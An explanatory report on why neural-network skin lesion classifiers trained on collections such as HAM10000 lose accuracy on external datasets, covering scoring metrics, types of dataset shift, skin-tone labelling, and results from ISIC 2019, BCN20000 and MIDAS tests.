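# Why skin lesion classifiers lose accuracy on new datasets, and whether multimodal training helps

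## What does a skin lesion classifier do, and what counts as out of distribution?

A skin lesion classifier is a computer program that takes a picture of a mark on the skin and returns a diagnosis, or an estimate of how likely the mark is to be cancer. Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, trained by adjusting millions of numerical weights until the network's answers match doctors' diagnoses for thousands of example images. Developers hope these programs will help find skin cancer early, especially melanoma, its deadliest type, in places where dermatologists are scarce.

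Most skin lesion classifiers are trained on a few image collections, and their accuracy often falls on images from other sources. Some research groups have proposed multimodal training as a remedy, which means training on text, several kinds of image or patient data in addition to single images. To judge how much accuracy is lost and whether multimodal training helps, readers need some terms for how a classifier works, how people score it, and how one set of images can differ from another.

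### From image to score

Skin lesion classifiers use two kinds of image. A dermoscopic image is a magnified picture taken through a dermatoscope, a lit lens that reveals structures under the skin surface. A clinical photograph is an ordinary picture of the skin taken with a camera or phone. The best-known dermoscopic training set is HAM10000, which contains 10,015 images in seven diagnostic classes (Tschandl, Rosendahl and Kittler, 2018, *The HAM10000 dataset*).

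A classifier trained on HAM10000 usually returns a score for each of the dataset's seven diagnostic categories. The scores add up to one, and the category with the highest score is the classifier's diagnosis. Other classifiers return a single score for "malignant", and the user flags every lesion that scores above some threshold.

Daneshjou and colleagues (2021) describe a typical training procedure in *Disparities in Dermatology AI*. They pooled their images and split them at random, 80% for training and 20% for testing. They shrank and cropped each picture to 299 by 299 pixels, and rotated and flipped the training pictures at random so that orientation would carry no information. They drew benign and malignant examples in equal numbers. For each batch, the training software computes a loss, which is large when the network gives a low score to the correct answer, and adjusts every weight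 slightly to reduce it. The team then picked the threshold that gave the best result on the test images. Many groups keep a third part of the data, the validation set, for such choices, because a test set that developers consult repeatedly is no longer a fair test.

A random split gives every image the same chance of landing in the test set, so the training and test sets share their cameras, clinics, patients, mix of diseases and labelling habits. The test result is therefore an in-distribution result, meaning that it describes performance on more images from the same source. It can overstate even that performance, since HAM10000 contains several pictures of some lesions, and a careless split can put one in the training set and a near-duplicate in the test set. In *ADAPT*, Sağlam, Özen and Yanikoglu (2026) avoided this by keeping all images of a lesion on the same side whenever they made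 their own splits.

Few groups train a classifier from random weights; most start with a pretrained network. Pretraining means first training the network on a large set of other images, often everyday photographs and often without any diagnoses. Fine-tuning then adjusts the network's weights for diagnosis by training it on labelled lesions. A linear probe leaves the pretrained network unchanged and fits only a linear classifier to its outputs. Kunwor, Poudel and colleagues (2026) point out in *Disease Burden over Skin Tone* that probe scores are modest because they measure how well a straight boundary separates the diagnoses in a fixed representation, and full training can do better. A foundation model is a large network pretrained on broad data and then adapted to many tasks; PanDerm and MONET are two built for dermatology.

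### Scoring a classifier

Suppose a clinic runs a classifier on 1,000 lesions, 100 of them malignant, with these (invented) results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malignant | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Benign | 180 | 720 | 900 |

Sensitivity is the share of malignant lesions that the classifier flags, here 70/100 = 0.70. Specificity is the share of benign lesions that it does not flag, 720/900 = 0.80. Balanced accuracy is the average of the two, 0.75. Plain accuracy is the share of all lesions that it classifies correctly, (70 + 720)/1,000 = 0.79.

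A program that never flags anything would have an accuracy of 0.90 on the same data, well above the real classifier's, even though it finds no cancer. Its balanced accuracy would be 0.50, the same as guessing.

Plain accuracy is similarly misleading on HAM10000. Of its 10,015 images, 6,705 show melanocytic nevi, or harmless moles, so a program that labels every image a mole is right 67% of the time. Its balanced accuracy over the seven classes is only one seventh, or 0.14. The two measures can also rank strong classifiers differently. In the 2018 challenge of the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC), which used HAM10000 for training, the winner had a balanced accuracy of 0.885 and a plain accuracy of 0.851, while the fourth-placed entry had 0.856 and 0.896. Codella, Rotemberg and colleagues (2019), in *Skin Lesion Analysis Toward Melanoma Detection 2018*, explain that the organisers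 ranked entries by balanced accuracy because the mix of diseases in the dataset, with its surplus of melanomas, may not match the mix in practice. However, rare classes make balanced accuracy noisy. HAM10000 has only 115 images of dermatofibroma, a benign nodule, so a 20% test split holds about 23, and a single error on one of them lowers balanced accuracy as much as some 58 errors on moles.

Unlike these figures, the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) doesn't depend on a threshold or a final choice of class. It is the probability that a randomly chosen malignant case scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one, with ties counting half. If two malignant lesions score 0.9 and 0.4, and three benign ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, there are six malignant–benign pairs. The malignant lesion scores higher in five of them, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. An AUC of 0.5 is no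 better than chance. Because the AUC depends only on the order of the scores, it doesn't measure whether the threshold is well chosen.

Accuracy and precision change when only the share of malignant cases changes, but sensitivity, specificity, balanced accuracy and AUC do not. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Performance metrics in machine learning*, write accuracy as a weighted average, prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × specificity. It therefore depends on the mix of patients even when the classifier behaves identically on each kind of lesion. Precision, the share of flagged lesions that are malignant, is 70/250, or 0.28, in the table. With 10 malignant lesions per 1,000 and the same sensitivity and specificity, it drops to 0.03.

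A skin lesion classifier's sensitivity can still change with the mix of cancers in a dataset, because "malignant" covers several diseases. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of basal cell carcinomas, a common and slow-growing cancer, and 60% of melanomas. Its sensitivity is 75% if the two are equally common, but 66% if melanomas make up four fifths of the cancers, even though neither the classifier nor the diseases have changed.

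### Four ways in which data can change

Call the image x and the diagnosis y. A dataset is a sample from a joint distribution p(x, y), the probability of meeting a given image together with a given diagnosis, and one can split this into two factors:

p(x, y) = p(y) p(x | y)

Here p(y) is how common each diagnosis is, and p(x | y) describes what lesions with that diagnosis look like in the images. This factorization follows the causal direction, from disease to appearance. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) uses skin lesions as its example. When the label comes from a biopsy, the disease causes the appearance, and editing the image would not change the lab result. This causal direction fits less well when experts assign the label by looking at the image, as they did for some of the benign lesions in HAM10000.

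Other writers use the factorization p(x, y) = p(y | x) p(x). In that scheme, the common term *covariate shift* means that the images change but the correct diagnosis for any given image does not. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) classifies changes of scanner and patient population as covariate shift. The biopsy-based order is more useful here because it separates how common a disease is from how it looks.

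The appearance of the images can change while the diagnoses and their frequencies stay the same, which means that p(x | y) changes. Weir, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating skin tone scales for dermatologic dataset labeling*, photographed patches of skin through dermatoscopes in four modes, using polarised or unpolarised light with the lens either touching the skin or held off it. They compared the colours in the images with readings from a colorimeter, an instrument that measures skin colour directly. Agreement was between 0.00 and 0.19 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and the colours shifted with the lighting. A mole photographed in two of these modes therefore has the same diagnosis but different pixel values. Castro and colleagues would call this acquisition shift, and they use "manifestation shift" for cases where the disease itself appears differently in the body. The two need different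 remedies because new camera settings can fix only acquisition shift.

In principle, prevalence can change while the appearance of each disease stays the same. In HAM10000, melanomas are 24 of the 3,954 images from a mole-monitoring system in Vienna and 342 of the 2,259 from a skin cancer practice in Queensland. If a lesion's appearance is ten times as likely in melanoma as in other lesions, then by Bayes' rule, seeing the image multiplies the odds of melanoma by ten. The probability of melanoma is then about 6% for the Viennese series and about 64% for the Queensland series. A network whose scores are right for one clinic will therefore be wrong for the other, even if every disease looks identical in both. Developers can also cause this shift by drawing benign and malignant examples in equal numbers, as in the recipe above, which trains the network for a population in which half of all lesions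 are cancers.

Labels can change meaning. *Melanoma Diagnosis in the Mihm Era*, a review of the field, reports that a team at Massachusetts General Hospital re-read lesions from 20 years earlier without knowing the original diagnoses, and classified about a third of those once called atypical nevi as melanoma. Such a change affects both terms of the factorisation, because melanoma becomes more common and the average melanoma looks more like a mole. Disagreement between pathologists working today has the same effect on a smaller scale. In *Assessment of Second-Opinion Strategies for Diagnoses of Cutaneous Melanocytic Lesions*, two pathologists who independently read the same case agreed 54.8% of the time on average. Castro and colleagues see no general remedy for this kind of change other than recalibrating the labels or annotating some of the images again.

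Finally, a new dataset can contain diagnoses that were absent from the training data. Kunwor and colleagues list eczema, ringworm (tinea), impetigo and scabies as conditions that are common in primary care but largely absent from cancer-centred collections. A seven-class network has no score for eczema, but its seven scores must still sum to one, and some lesion type will score highest. This goes beyond prevalence shift, because the usual correction multiplies by the ratio of new to old frequency, and here the old frequency is zero.

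A dataset is *out of distribution* when its images, patients, diseases or labels differ from those in the training data. Out-of-distribution detection is the narrower research problem of getting software to recognise unfamiliar images and withhold a diagnosis. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Dermatology using Input Perturbation and Subset Scanning* (2021) tests this on images of diseases held back from training and on photographs taken under unknown conditions.

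An external dataset is a test collection from a source that contributed no training data. The 2018 ISIC challenge had 1,512 test images. Of these, 1,196 came from the same sources in Austria and Australia as the training set, and the other 316, the external part, came from Turkey, New Zealand, Sweden and Argentina. The term "external" describes only where images came from, not how much or in what way they differ from the training images.

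In practice, datasets differ in several ways at once. *Robust and Efficient Medical Imaging with Self-Supervision* (2022) compares skin images from US clinics with others from Australia and New Zealand, and lists differences in equipment, demographics, disease prevalence and season. The contrast is sharper between HAM10000 and the Diverse Dermatology Images (DDI) collection, which Daneshjou and colleagues built from Stanford clinic records. DDI has clinical photographs instead of dermoscopic images, many more patients with dark skin, and diseases with an incidence below 1 in 10,000. Its benign lesions had all worried a doctor enough to be biopsied. Its labels include borderline cases settled by extra laboratory tests, whereas Tschandl and colleagues excluded ambiguous cases from HAM10000. The overall share of malignant lesions is about the only thing that is similar, at 22% in the first version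 of DDI and 20% in HAM10000 if its class of very early squamous cancers and their precursors is counted as malignant.

A drop in AUC between two such collections does not show which of these causes is responsible. Trying remedies without knowing the cause is also unreliable, because a remedy for one kind of shift can fail under another. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024), which covers X-rays, mammograms and retinal photographs, notes that light recalibration of the outputs often corrects a prevalence shift but assumes that no other shift is present, and that a method that handles scanner changes fails when prevalence changes.

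### Skin tone and the Fitzpatrick scale

Skin tone affects how a lesion looks, so researchers check whether a classifier does worse on dark skin. This requires a skin label for each patient, and most researchers use the Fitzpatrick skin type. The scale runs from type I (always burns, never tans) through type III (burns at first, then tans) to type VI (never burns, always tans darkly). The photograph collection Fitzpatrick17k is named after it.

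The Harvard dermatologist Thomas Fitzpatrick devised his skin type scale in 1975 to choose the dose of ultraviolet light for white patients with psoriasis (Goon, Banfield and colleagues, 2021, *Skin cancers in skin types IV–VI*), not to measure skin colour. Types V and VI were added later. According to *Clinical and Biological Characterization of Skin Pigmentation Diversity*, they are based on pigmentation or ethnic origin, whereas types I to IV are based on the response to sunlight. Goon and colleagues add that the description "never burns" is false for dark skin.

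Weir and colleagues compared the types with colorimeter readings and found that measured colour varied widely among people of the same type. The ten shades of the Monk scale, a newer chart designed for labelling images, formed tighter groups, although no scale they tried grouped colours well. Labelling from images adds further error. When the team asked online annotators to judge the type from dermoscopic images, the majority answer matched the dermatologist's in 55.8% of cases overall and only 36.1% of type IV cases.

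Observers still disagree about skin tone when they use a better chart. In *Validity of two subjective skin tone scales* (Cu, Dundas and colleagues, 2025), three people rated facial photographs of 90 hospital patients. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement between pairs of raters ranged from 0.29 to 0.63 with Fitzpatrick types and from 0.30 to 0.64 with Monk shades. The raters also tended to score patients who called themselves light as darker, and those who called themselves dark as lighter.

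Skin tone labeling errors that put some light-skinned patients in the dark group and some dark-skinned patients in the light group usually make a real gap in accuracy look smaller than it is. Bad lighting is a worse problem because it can affect both the skin tone label and the classifier's output, which may make the gap look either larger or smaller. Daneshjou and colleagues reduced both risks for DDI by taking the skin type from the clinical notes and having two dermatologists review it against the photographs. They also compared types I–II with types V–VI, so a one-step error rarely moves a patient from one group to the other.

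## How do HAM10000, Fitzpatrick17k and the other collections differ?

A researcher who trains a classifier on HAM10000 can test it on several other public collections. These differ from HAM10000 in their cameras, patients and diseases, in the evidence for each diagnosis, and in the reason for taking each picture.

### HAM10000

Tschandl and colleagues assembled HAM10000 from dermoscopic images collected over 20 years at two sites. The dermatology department of the Medical University of Vienna is a referral centre for people at high risk of melanoma, who often have many moles. Cliff Rosendahl's skin cancer practice in Queensland provides primary care in an area where skin cancer is common, and its patients typically have severe sun damage. The oldest Viennese images are scanned slides, and the rest come from several makes of dermatoscope.

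HAM10000 has 6,705 images of moles and 1,113 of melanomas. Several later papers swap these two numbers. The other five classes are benign keratoses, basal cell carcinoma, vascular lesions, dermatofibroma, and a combined class of actinic keratosis (a precursor of squamous cell carcinoma) and Bowen's disease (a very early form of it).

Pathologists confirmed the diagnosis under the microscope for 53.3% of the images, including, according to ISIC, every malignant one. The remaining labels are based on weaker evidence. A mole counted as benign if it had not changed over three follow-up visits or 1.5 years. Confocal microscopy, which shows living skin in near-cellular detail, confirmed some benign keratoses on the face. For typical benign lesions, two of the authors had to reach the same unequivocal diagnosis independently.

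In HAM10000, the way diagnoses were confirmed varies with the source of the images. All the Queensland images have a pathology report, but only 1.2% of the images from MoleMax, the Viennese mole-monitoring system, have one. MoleMax also supplied more than half of the moles and only 2% of the melanomas, so a network could use the look of a MoleMax image as a clue that the lesion is benign.

Tschandl and colleagues removed blurred images, lesions without pigment, and lesions on the eye, under a nail or on mucous membranes from HAM10000. They also corrected some images by hand that were poorly exposed or had a yellow or green cast. The ISIC Archive's *Challenge 2018* record lists 7,470 separate lesions but no patient identifiers, so nobody can ensure that all of a patient's lesions are on the same side of a train–test split.

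### Fitzpatrick17k

Fitzpatrick17k contains 16,577 clinical photographs of 114 skin conditions. Groh, Harris and colleagues collected them for *Evaluating Deep Neural Networks Trained on Clinical Images in Dermatology* (2021), taking 12,672 from the online atlas DermaAmin and 3,905 from another, Atlas Dermatologico. The photographs vary widely in framing and lighting, and some carry watermarks, as *CIRCLe* (2022) points out.

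Fitzpatrick17k takes its diagnoses from the atlases that supplied its images, and Groh and colleagues do not know whether a biopsy confirmed them. They asked a dermatologist to check a random sample of 504 images. The dermatologist judged 69.0% clearly diagnostic of the labelled condition and 3.4% wrongly labelled, and most of the rest fell in between. *Investigating the Quality of DermaMNIST and Fitzpatrick17k Dermatological Image Datasets* (2024) examines the labelling errors in more detail.

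Two to five annotators without dermatology training rated the skin type in each image. On 312 images that a dermatologist also rated, their ratings matched the dermatologist's 25% to 59% of the time, depending on the skin type, and were within one type 71% to 85% of the time. By their labels, the two lightest types have 3.6 times as many images as the two darkest, and 25 of the 114 conditions have no images of type VI skin.

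### How little the labels overlap

Anyone who tests a HAM10000 classifier on Fitzpatrick17k must first match the two sets of labels. Groh and colleagues also sort their images into nine broad categories, which allow a rough match:

| HAM10000 class | Images | Nearest Fitzpatrick17k category | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moles | 6,705 | Benign melanocytic | 236 |
| Melanoma | 1,113 | Malignant melanoma | 573 |
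| Benign keratoses | 1,099 | Benign epidermal | 931 |
| Basal cell carcinoma; actinic keratosis and Bowen's disease | 841 | Malignant epidermal | 1,352 |
| Dermatofibroma; vascular lesions | 257 | Benign dermal | 1,067 |
| None | – | Inflammatory (10,886), inherited disorders (1,194), skin lymphoma (182), malignant dermal (156) | 12,418 |

Three quarters of Fitzpatrick17k has no counterpart in HAM10000. The actual overlap is smaller than the remaining quarter, because Fitzpatrick17k's categories are broader than HAM10000's classes. "Malignant epidermal", for example, can include invasive squamous cell carcinoma, which HAM10000 lacks.

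Moles and melanomas are the only diagnoses that match reasonably closely between the two collections. They make up 78% of HAM10000 and 5% of Fitzpatrick17k. If a test is limited to these two, melanomas make up 14% of the remaining HAM10000 images and 71% of the remaining Fitzpatrick17k images. The classifier would still train on magnified images from patients at two clinics, with melanomas confirmed by biopsy, and be tested on ordinary photographs from atlases, with melanomas identified by caption. Training on HAM10000 and testing on Fitzpatrick17k therefore changes image type, diseases, patients and label quality together.

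### Six other collections

Some collections that look external to HAM10000 include its images. The 25,331 training images that ISIC released for its 2019 challenge came from HAM10000, a New York cancer centre and BCN20000, a set of 18,946 dermoscopic images from a Barcelona referral hospital. In *BCN20000*, Hernández-Pérez, Combalia and colleagues (2024) deliberately kept lesions that HAM10000 excludes, such as those on nails and mucous membranes and those with little pigment. Melanomas make up 23% of the BCN20000 training images, about twice their share of HAM10000. Of the 6,533 BCN20000 test images, 2,040 show something outside the eight training classes, such as a scar, an inflamed patch or a melanoma that is not a primary tumour.

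MILK10k pairs a close-up photograph with a dermoscopic image for each of 5,240 lesions. *MILK10k* (2025) reports 48 diagnoses from five centres. The dataset groups these diagnoses into 11 classes, some with fewer than ten samples according to *PRISM*, a paper on diagnosis from several kinds of data. The ISIC Archive's *MILK10k Benchmark* record for the accompanying test set lists the Medical University of Vienna and the University of Queensland among the contributors, so MILK10k is only partly external to HAM10000.

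*PAD-UFES-20* (Pacheco, Lima and colleagues, 2020) contains 2,298 smartphone photographs, of which only 52 show melanoma. The photographs come from a programme that treats skin lesions for free in 11 towns in the Brazilian state of Espírito Santo. Most of the patients descend from European immigrants, and many have spent their working lives on farms in the sun.

Actinic keratosis accounts for 730 of the PAD-UFES-20 images. Pacheco and colleagues class it as benign, which makes 47% of the images malignant. Counting it as malignant raises the share to 79%. Chiou, Omiye and colleagues compared four published classifiers in *Multimodal Image Dataset for AI-based Skin Cancer (MIDAS) Benchmarking* and found that two treat actinic keratosis as benign and two as malignant. Class boundaries also differ, since PAD-UFES-20 groups Bowen's disease with squamous cell carcinoma and HAM10000 groups it with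 actinic keratosis. A catch-all class doesn't make the labels consistent. *BenchMD* (2023) maps HAM10000, BCN20000 and PAD-UFES-20 onto five shared labels, but its "other diseases" label includes benign keratoses from HAM10000 and not from BCN20000.

Chiou and colleagues built MIDAS by enrolling patients as they came to the clinic, instead of searching old records. They photographed each lesion through a dermatoscope and with an iPhone or iPad from 15 and 30 centimetres, so researchers can compare image types on the same lesion. Of 1,048 dermoscopic images of biopsied lesions, 935 fit one of HAM10000's seven classes, with two dermatologists settling the doubtful cases. The public download, Stanford AIMI's *MRA-MIDAS*, contains only the Stanford patients.

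DDI has a narrower purpose, which is to compare light and dark skin. Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues (2022, *Disparities in Dermatology AI Performance on a Diverse, Curated Clinical Image Set*) began with biopsies from Stanford patients who described themselves as Black, Hispanic or Latino. For each lesion on type V–VI skin, they looked for one with the same diagnosis on type I–II skin, in a patient of the same sex and similar age. The two diagnoses had to fall within three years of each other so that the phone cameras would be comparable. Matching makes the comparison fairer, but the resulting mix of cases differs from that of any real clinic. Stanford University has since released DDI-2, with 665 photographs of patients who identify as Asian, a group missing from DDI.

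Ward, Li and colleagues (2024) collected SCIN outside the clinic, using Google Search ads to invite people in the United States to send in pictures of their own skin problems (*Creating an Empirical Dermatology Dataset Through Crowdsourcing With Web Search Advertisements*). An earlier version of the study, *Crowdsourcing Dermatology Images with Google Search Ads* (2024), reports that more than 97.5% of the contributions were genuine images of skin conditions.

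| Collection | Source | Device | Size | Diagnoses | How labels were confirmed | Skin types | How cases were selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAM10000 | Vienna; Queensland | Dermatoscopes | 10,015 images, 7,470 lesions | 7 classes | Pathology for 53.3%; otherwise follow-up, confocal microscopy or expert consensus | Not recorded | Pigmented lesions; ambiguous diagnoses removed |
| Fitzpatrick17k | Two online atlases | Various cameras | 16,577 images | 114 conditions | Atlas label; biopsy status unknown | I–II: 7,755; III–IV: 6,089; V–VI: 2,168; unknown: 565 | Atlas images; at least 53 per condition |
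| ISIC 2019 (with BCN20000) | Barcelona; HAM10000; New York | Dermatoscopes | 25,331 training and 8,238 test images | 8 classes, plus an outlier class in the test set | BCN20000: pathology for all cancers; pathology, confocal microscopy or two dermatologists for benign lesions | Not recorded | BCN20000: hospital patients, including difficult body sites |
| PAD-UFES-20 | Espírito Santo, Brazil | Smartphones | 2,298 images, 1,641 lesions | 6 classes | Biopsy for 58.4%, including all cancers; otherwise dermatologists' consensus | Known for 579 of 1,373 patients | Commonest diagnoses only; inconclusive biopsies removed |
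| DDI | Stanford clinics | Mostly clinic smartphones | 656 images, 570 patients | Common and rare lesions, benign and malignant | Pathology for all | I–II: 208; III–IV: 241; V–VI: 207 | Biopsied lesions; types I–II matched to V–VI |
| SCIN | US internet users | Contributors' own devices | 10,408 images, 5,033 contributions | Common skin conditions | Dermatologists' labels | Estimated Fitzpatrick and Monk labels | Volunteers who answered search ads |
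| MIDAS | Stanford; Cleveland Clinic | Dermatoscope; iPhone or iPad | 3,830 images, 1,290 lesions | Benign, malignant and inflammatory lesions | Pathology for 81.1% of lesions; two dermatologists for the rest | III–VI: 16.8% of patients | Lesions of concern, mostly biopsied, plus some benign-looking controls |
| MILK10k | Austria, Turkey, US, North Macedonia, Australia | Dermatoscope and close-up camera | 10,480 images, 5,240 lesions | 48 diagnoses in 11 classes | Pathology for 95.7% | Own six-step scale; mostly middle tones | Suspected cancers, from past records |

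### Why some collections are harder than others

Doctors biopsy a lesion when they suspect cancer, so the benign lesions in a biopsied collection are mostly ones that looked suspicious. Suppose a clinic sees 1,000 benign lesions, of which 900 are plainly harmless and 100 are ambiguous. A classifier wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones and 40% of the ambiguous ones, which gives it a specificity of 91.5%. The doctors biopsy 20 of the harmless lesions and 80 of the ambiguous ones. On those 100 lesions the same classifier raises 33 false alarms, and its specificity is 67%. (The numbers are invented.)

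Daneshjou and colleagues acknowledge this effect in DDI. It should be weaker in HAM10000, where only about two fifths of the benign images have a pathology report, judging by the class counts and the overall pathology rate. The consensus labels especially favour easy cases, because two experts had to find the diagnosis unequivocal. It is less clear whether the MoleMax moles are easy cases, because the Viennese doctors mostly monitor moles that look atypical, but a mole got its benign label only if it then stayed the same.

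The biopsied lesions in MIDAS were hard for doctors too. The treating dermatologists examined the patients in person, but before the biopsy results came back, their first-choice diagnoses were right about whether the lesion was malignant in 79.3% of cases.

Doctors biopsy nearly all the cancers they recognise, so collections of biopsied lesions include the obvious ones. A cancer that looks harmless may never be biopsied, and it is then either missing from the data or labelled benign. Sensitivity measured on biopsied lesions may therefore be higher than it would be for all the cancers among a clinic's patients, while specificity is lower than it would be for all their benign lesions.

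A hard collection can produce low scores without any dataset shift. Combalia, Codella and colleagues (2019) first described the Barcelona images in *BCN20000*, and wrote that most of them were hard to diagnose and that the lesions had to be cut out. When Hernández-Pérez and colleagues trained six standard networks on BCN20000 and tested them on held-out images from the same collection, the best reached a balanced accuracy of 0.46. The winner of the 2018 ISIC challenge had scored 0.885 on a test set drawn mainly from the HAM10000 sources. The two figures are not strictly comparable, since the Barcelona networks were simple baselines and had to separate eight classes instead of seven. Still, a classifier trained on HAM10000 would probably lose some accuracy on BCN20000 even if there were no dataset shift. A tester needs a second classifier, trained on the new source, to separate the effect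 of difficulty from the effect of shift.

Atlases select in the opposite direction. Their editors have reason to prefer typical, well-developed cases, because an atlas exists to show readers what a disease looks like. Stanford University says that its DDI images, by contrast, "are not meant to be text book examples". Typical images also seem easier to classify. When Groh and colleagues trained a network to distinguish Fitzpatrick17k's 114 conditions, it correctly classified 26.7% of the images that the dermatologist had judged clearly diagnostic, against 20.2% of a random sample. Part of that difference may be because the network had about a quarter more training images in the first test. The dermatologist found only 69% of the sampled images clearly diagnostic, so Fitzpatrick17k is far from a pure set of textbook cases.

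SCIN's images come from people who searched the web about a rash and agreed to photograph it. These people may have mild or early disease that would never reach a specialist or appear in an atlas. A dermatologist labels the condition from the photos and the contributor's answers, usually without a biopsy to confirm the diagnosis.

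## How much accuracy is lost on new data?

In most tests on new data, skin lesion classifiers score lower than their developers reported. The loss ranges from almost nothing to more than 25 percentage points.

### The 2019 ISIC challenge

For the 2019 ISIC challenge, 64 teams trained classifiers mostly on images from HAM10000 and BCN20000 and submitted 129 sets of predictions for 8,238 test images. *Validation of artificial intelligence prediction models for skin cancer diagnosis* (Combalia, Codella and colleagues, 2022) reports separate results for the HAM10000 and Barcelona parts of the test set. The best entry had a balanced accuracy of 82.0% on the HAM10000 part and 58.8% on the Barcelona part, a difference of 23.2 points. The average difference over all entries was 22.3 points, so the best classifier lost about as much accuracy as a typical one. The mean AUC fell much less, from 0.981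 to 0.907.

This result did not come from a strict external test, although it is often cited as evidence of poor generalisation. Both hospitals had also supplied training images, so the networks had already trained on thousands of Barcelona lesions. Much of the difference probably arises because the Barcelona images are harder to classify. *Unsupervised Approaches for Out-Of-Distribution Dermoscopic Lesion Detection* (2021) also found evidence that the two sources differ in difficulty. A classifier trained on HAM10000 alone would presumably do even worse on the Barcelona images.

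Almost a third of the images in the Barcelona part showed diagnoses that were absent from the training data. Entrants could assign such images to a ninth category, "not trained", but almost none did so reliably. The winning entry recognised 1.6% of them, even though its developers had collected extra pictures of healthy skin, warts and cysts to help it do so. The average for the top 25 teams was 11%, about what random guessing among nine categories would achieve. These teams' classifiers labelled 47.1% of the unfamiliar images as cancer, most often as basal cell carcinoma. Combalia and colleagues suggest that this happened because scars and inflamed skin are pink, as are most basal cell carcinomas. In a comparison on part of the test set, dermatologists recognised 26% of the unfamiliar images, against 6% for the algorithms.

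Diagnoses missing from the training data account for only part of the fall in balanced accuracy. The median entry scored 0.68 on the HAM10000 part, 0.49 on Barcelona images of the eight familiar classes, and 0.42 once images of the missing diagnoses were included. About 19 of the 26 points were therefore lost on diagnoses that were in the training data.

The other seven points are a poor measure of how much harm the unfamiliar images would do in a clinic, because adding a ninth class with no correct answers multiplies balanced accuracy by 8/9, however many images that class contains. This alone would lower balanced accuracy from 0.49 to 0.44. In plain accuracy, the same images would count in proportion to their number.

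### From HAM10000 to BCN20000

Vaussenat, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroPlast*, came closer to a true external test by training a network on HAM10000 alone and running it on BCN20000 without retraining. Accuracy fell from 81.7% to 65.2%, and melanoma sensitivity from 45.2% to 18.6%.

However, this classifier was weak to begin with. The team built it to test a new activation function, the formula that each artificial neuron applies to its input. They trained it from random weights, partly to imitate the outputs of a pretrained network, EfficientNet-B0, which itself reached 89.9% on HAM10000. The team reported Barcelona results only for their own network, so we can't tell from this experiment whether a stronger classifier would have lost less accuracy.

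The starting figure of 81.7% is also slightly too high, because it comes from a split by image. When Vaussenat and colleagues kept all pictures of a lesion in the same split, accuracy on HAM10000 was 79.5%. From that baseline, the loss is 14.3 percentage points instead of 16.5.

Plain accuracy also exaggerates the change because melanomas are about twice as common in BCN20000 as in HAM10000, and the network classifies them less accurately than moles. On HAM10000, it correctly labelled 95.6% of moles but fewer than half of the melanomas. The fall in melanoma sensitivity is more worrying because the higher share of melanomas cannot explain it. It could still partly reflect the kind of melanoma, since BCN20000 includes tumours on nails and tumours with little pigment.

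Some papers report much smaller losses for classifiers trained on HAM10000, such as the suspiciously small 1.5 points in *EnsembleSkinNet*.

### Private cohorts

Private hospital collections are useful for testing because their images are unlikely to appear in public training data. A 2025 preprint, *Out-of-Distribution Performance Analysis of Skin Lesion Classifiers for dermoscopic images*, used such images to test four standard networks (AlexNet, VGG, ResNet and DenseNet) trained on public datasets to separate malignant from non-malignant lesions. VGG did best on held-out public images, with an AUC of 0.895.

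On the private collections, VGG's performance was fairly consistent overall but dropped markedly in some patient groups, particularly those whose ages and diagnoses differed most from the training data. The abstract doesn't include figures for these drops, so the study is better evidence of where losses occur than of their size.

### Four published classifiers on MIDAS

Chiou and colleagues tested four existing classifiers on the biopsied lesions in MIDAS. They did not change the networks or thresholds, so the results show how the classifiers would perform if a clinic installed them.

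| Classifier | Training images | Task | Measure | Earlier result | MIDAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADAE | Dermoscopic, from several centres | Melanoma or not | AUC | 0.857 | 0.82 |
| | | | Sensitivity | 96.8% | 96.9% |
| | | | Specificity | 37.4% | 13.1% |
| HCI | HAM10000 | Malignant or benign | Sensitivity | 58.7% | 58.2% |
| | | | Specificity | 93.3% | 77.5% |
| ModelDerm | Clinical photographs, largely from South Korea | Malignant or benign | AUC | 0.86 | 0.68 |
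| | | | Sensitivity | 62.7% | 46.8% |
| | | | Specificity | 90.0% | 79.0% |
| DeepDerm | Dermoscopic and clinical, from ISIC, Edinburgh and Stanford | Benign, malignant or not a tumour | Accuracy | 72.1% | 43.3% |

ADAE, which has the longest record of the four, won ISIC's 2020 melanoma challenge with an AUC of 0.949 on images from six centres. Its AUC fell to 0.857 when Marchetti and colleagues (2023) tested it on new patients in New York, in *Prospective validation of dermoscopy-based open-source artificial intelligence for melanoma diagnosis*. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* (Pham, Chan and colleagues, 2026) gives the specificity in that study as 37.4%, on 603 lesions, 95 of them melanomas.

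ADAE's threshold is set for at least 95% sensitivity, and it met that target on MIDAS, but it also flagged about seven in eight of the lesions that were not melanoma. The mix of lesions in MIDAS explains little of this low specificity. ADAE is intended for lesions that a doctor already suspects of being melanoma, and MIDAS contains many that no doctor would mistake for melanoma, but when Chiou and colleagues looked only at moles, melanomas and related growths, specificity rose to just 17.0%.

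The HCI model is the most direct test of HAM10000 training, and its results appear to include an exception. Chiou and colleagues report an overall accuracy of 84.2% across the seven HAM10000 classes, slightly above the 80.3% in the original study. But they also report a sensitivity of 43.3% across those classes, which is inconsistent with the accuracy figure if "accuracy" means the share of images diagnosed correctly. Given the number of images in each class, a network that diagnosed 84.2% of them correctly would have an average sensitivity of at least 55%, even if it made its mistakes on the rarest classes.

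The most likely explanation is that 84.2% is an average over seven yes-or-no questions (mole or not, melanoma or not, and so on). A wrong diagnosis counts as an error on only two of the seven: the true class and the one the network chose. An average error of 15.8% then means about 55% of the diagnoses were wrong and 45% were right. If the original 80.3% was an ordinary accuracy, the HCI model lost about 35 points instead of gaining four.

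DeepDerm's accuracy was 43.3%, not far above the 33% expected from random guessing among three classes. It correctly classified 28.0% of the malignant lesions and most often misclassified the rest as inflammatory disease.

Chiou and colleagues excluded the dermoscopic images that fit none of the HCI model's seven classes, and the 3% of photographs in which ModelDerm could not detect a lesion. These exclusions made the test slightly easier for the classifiers.

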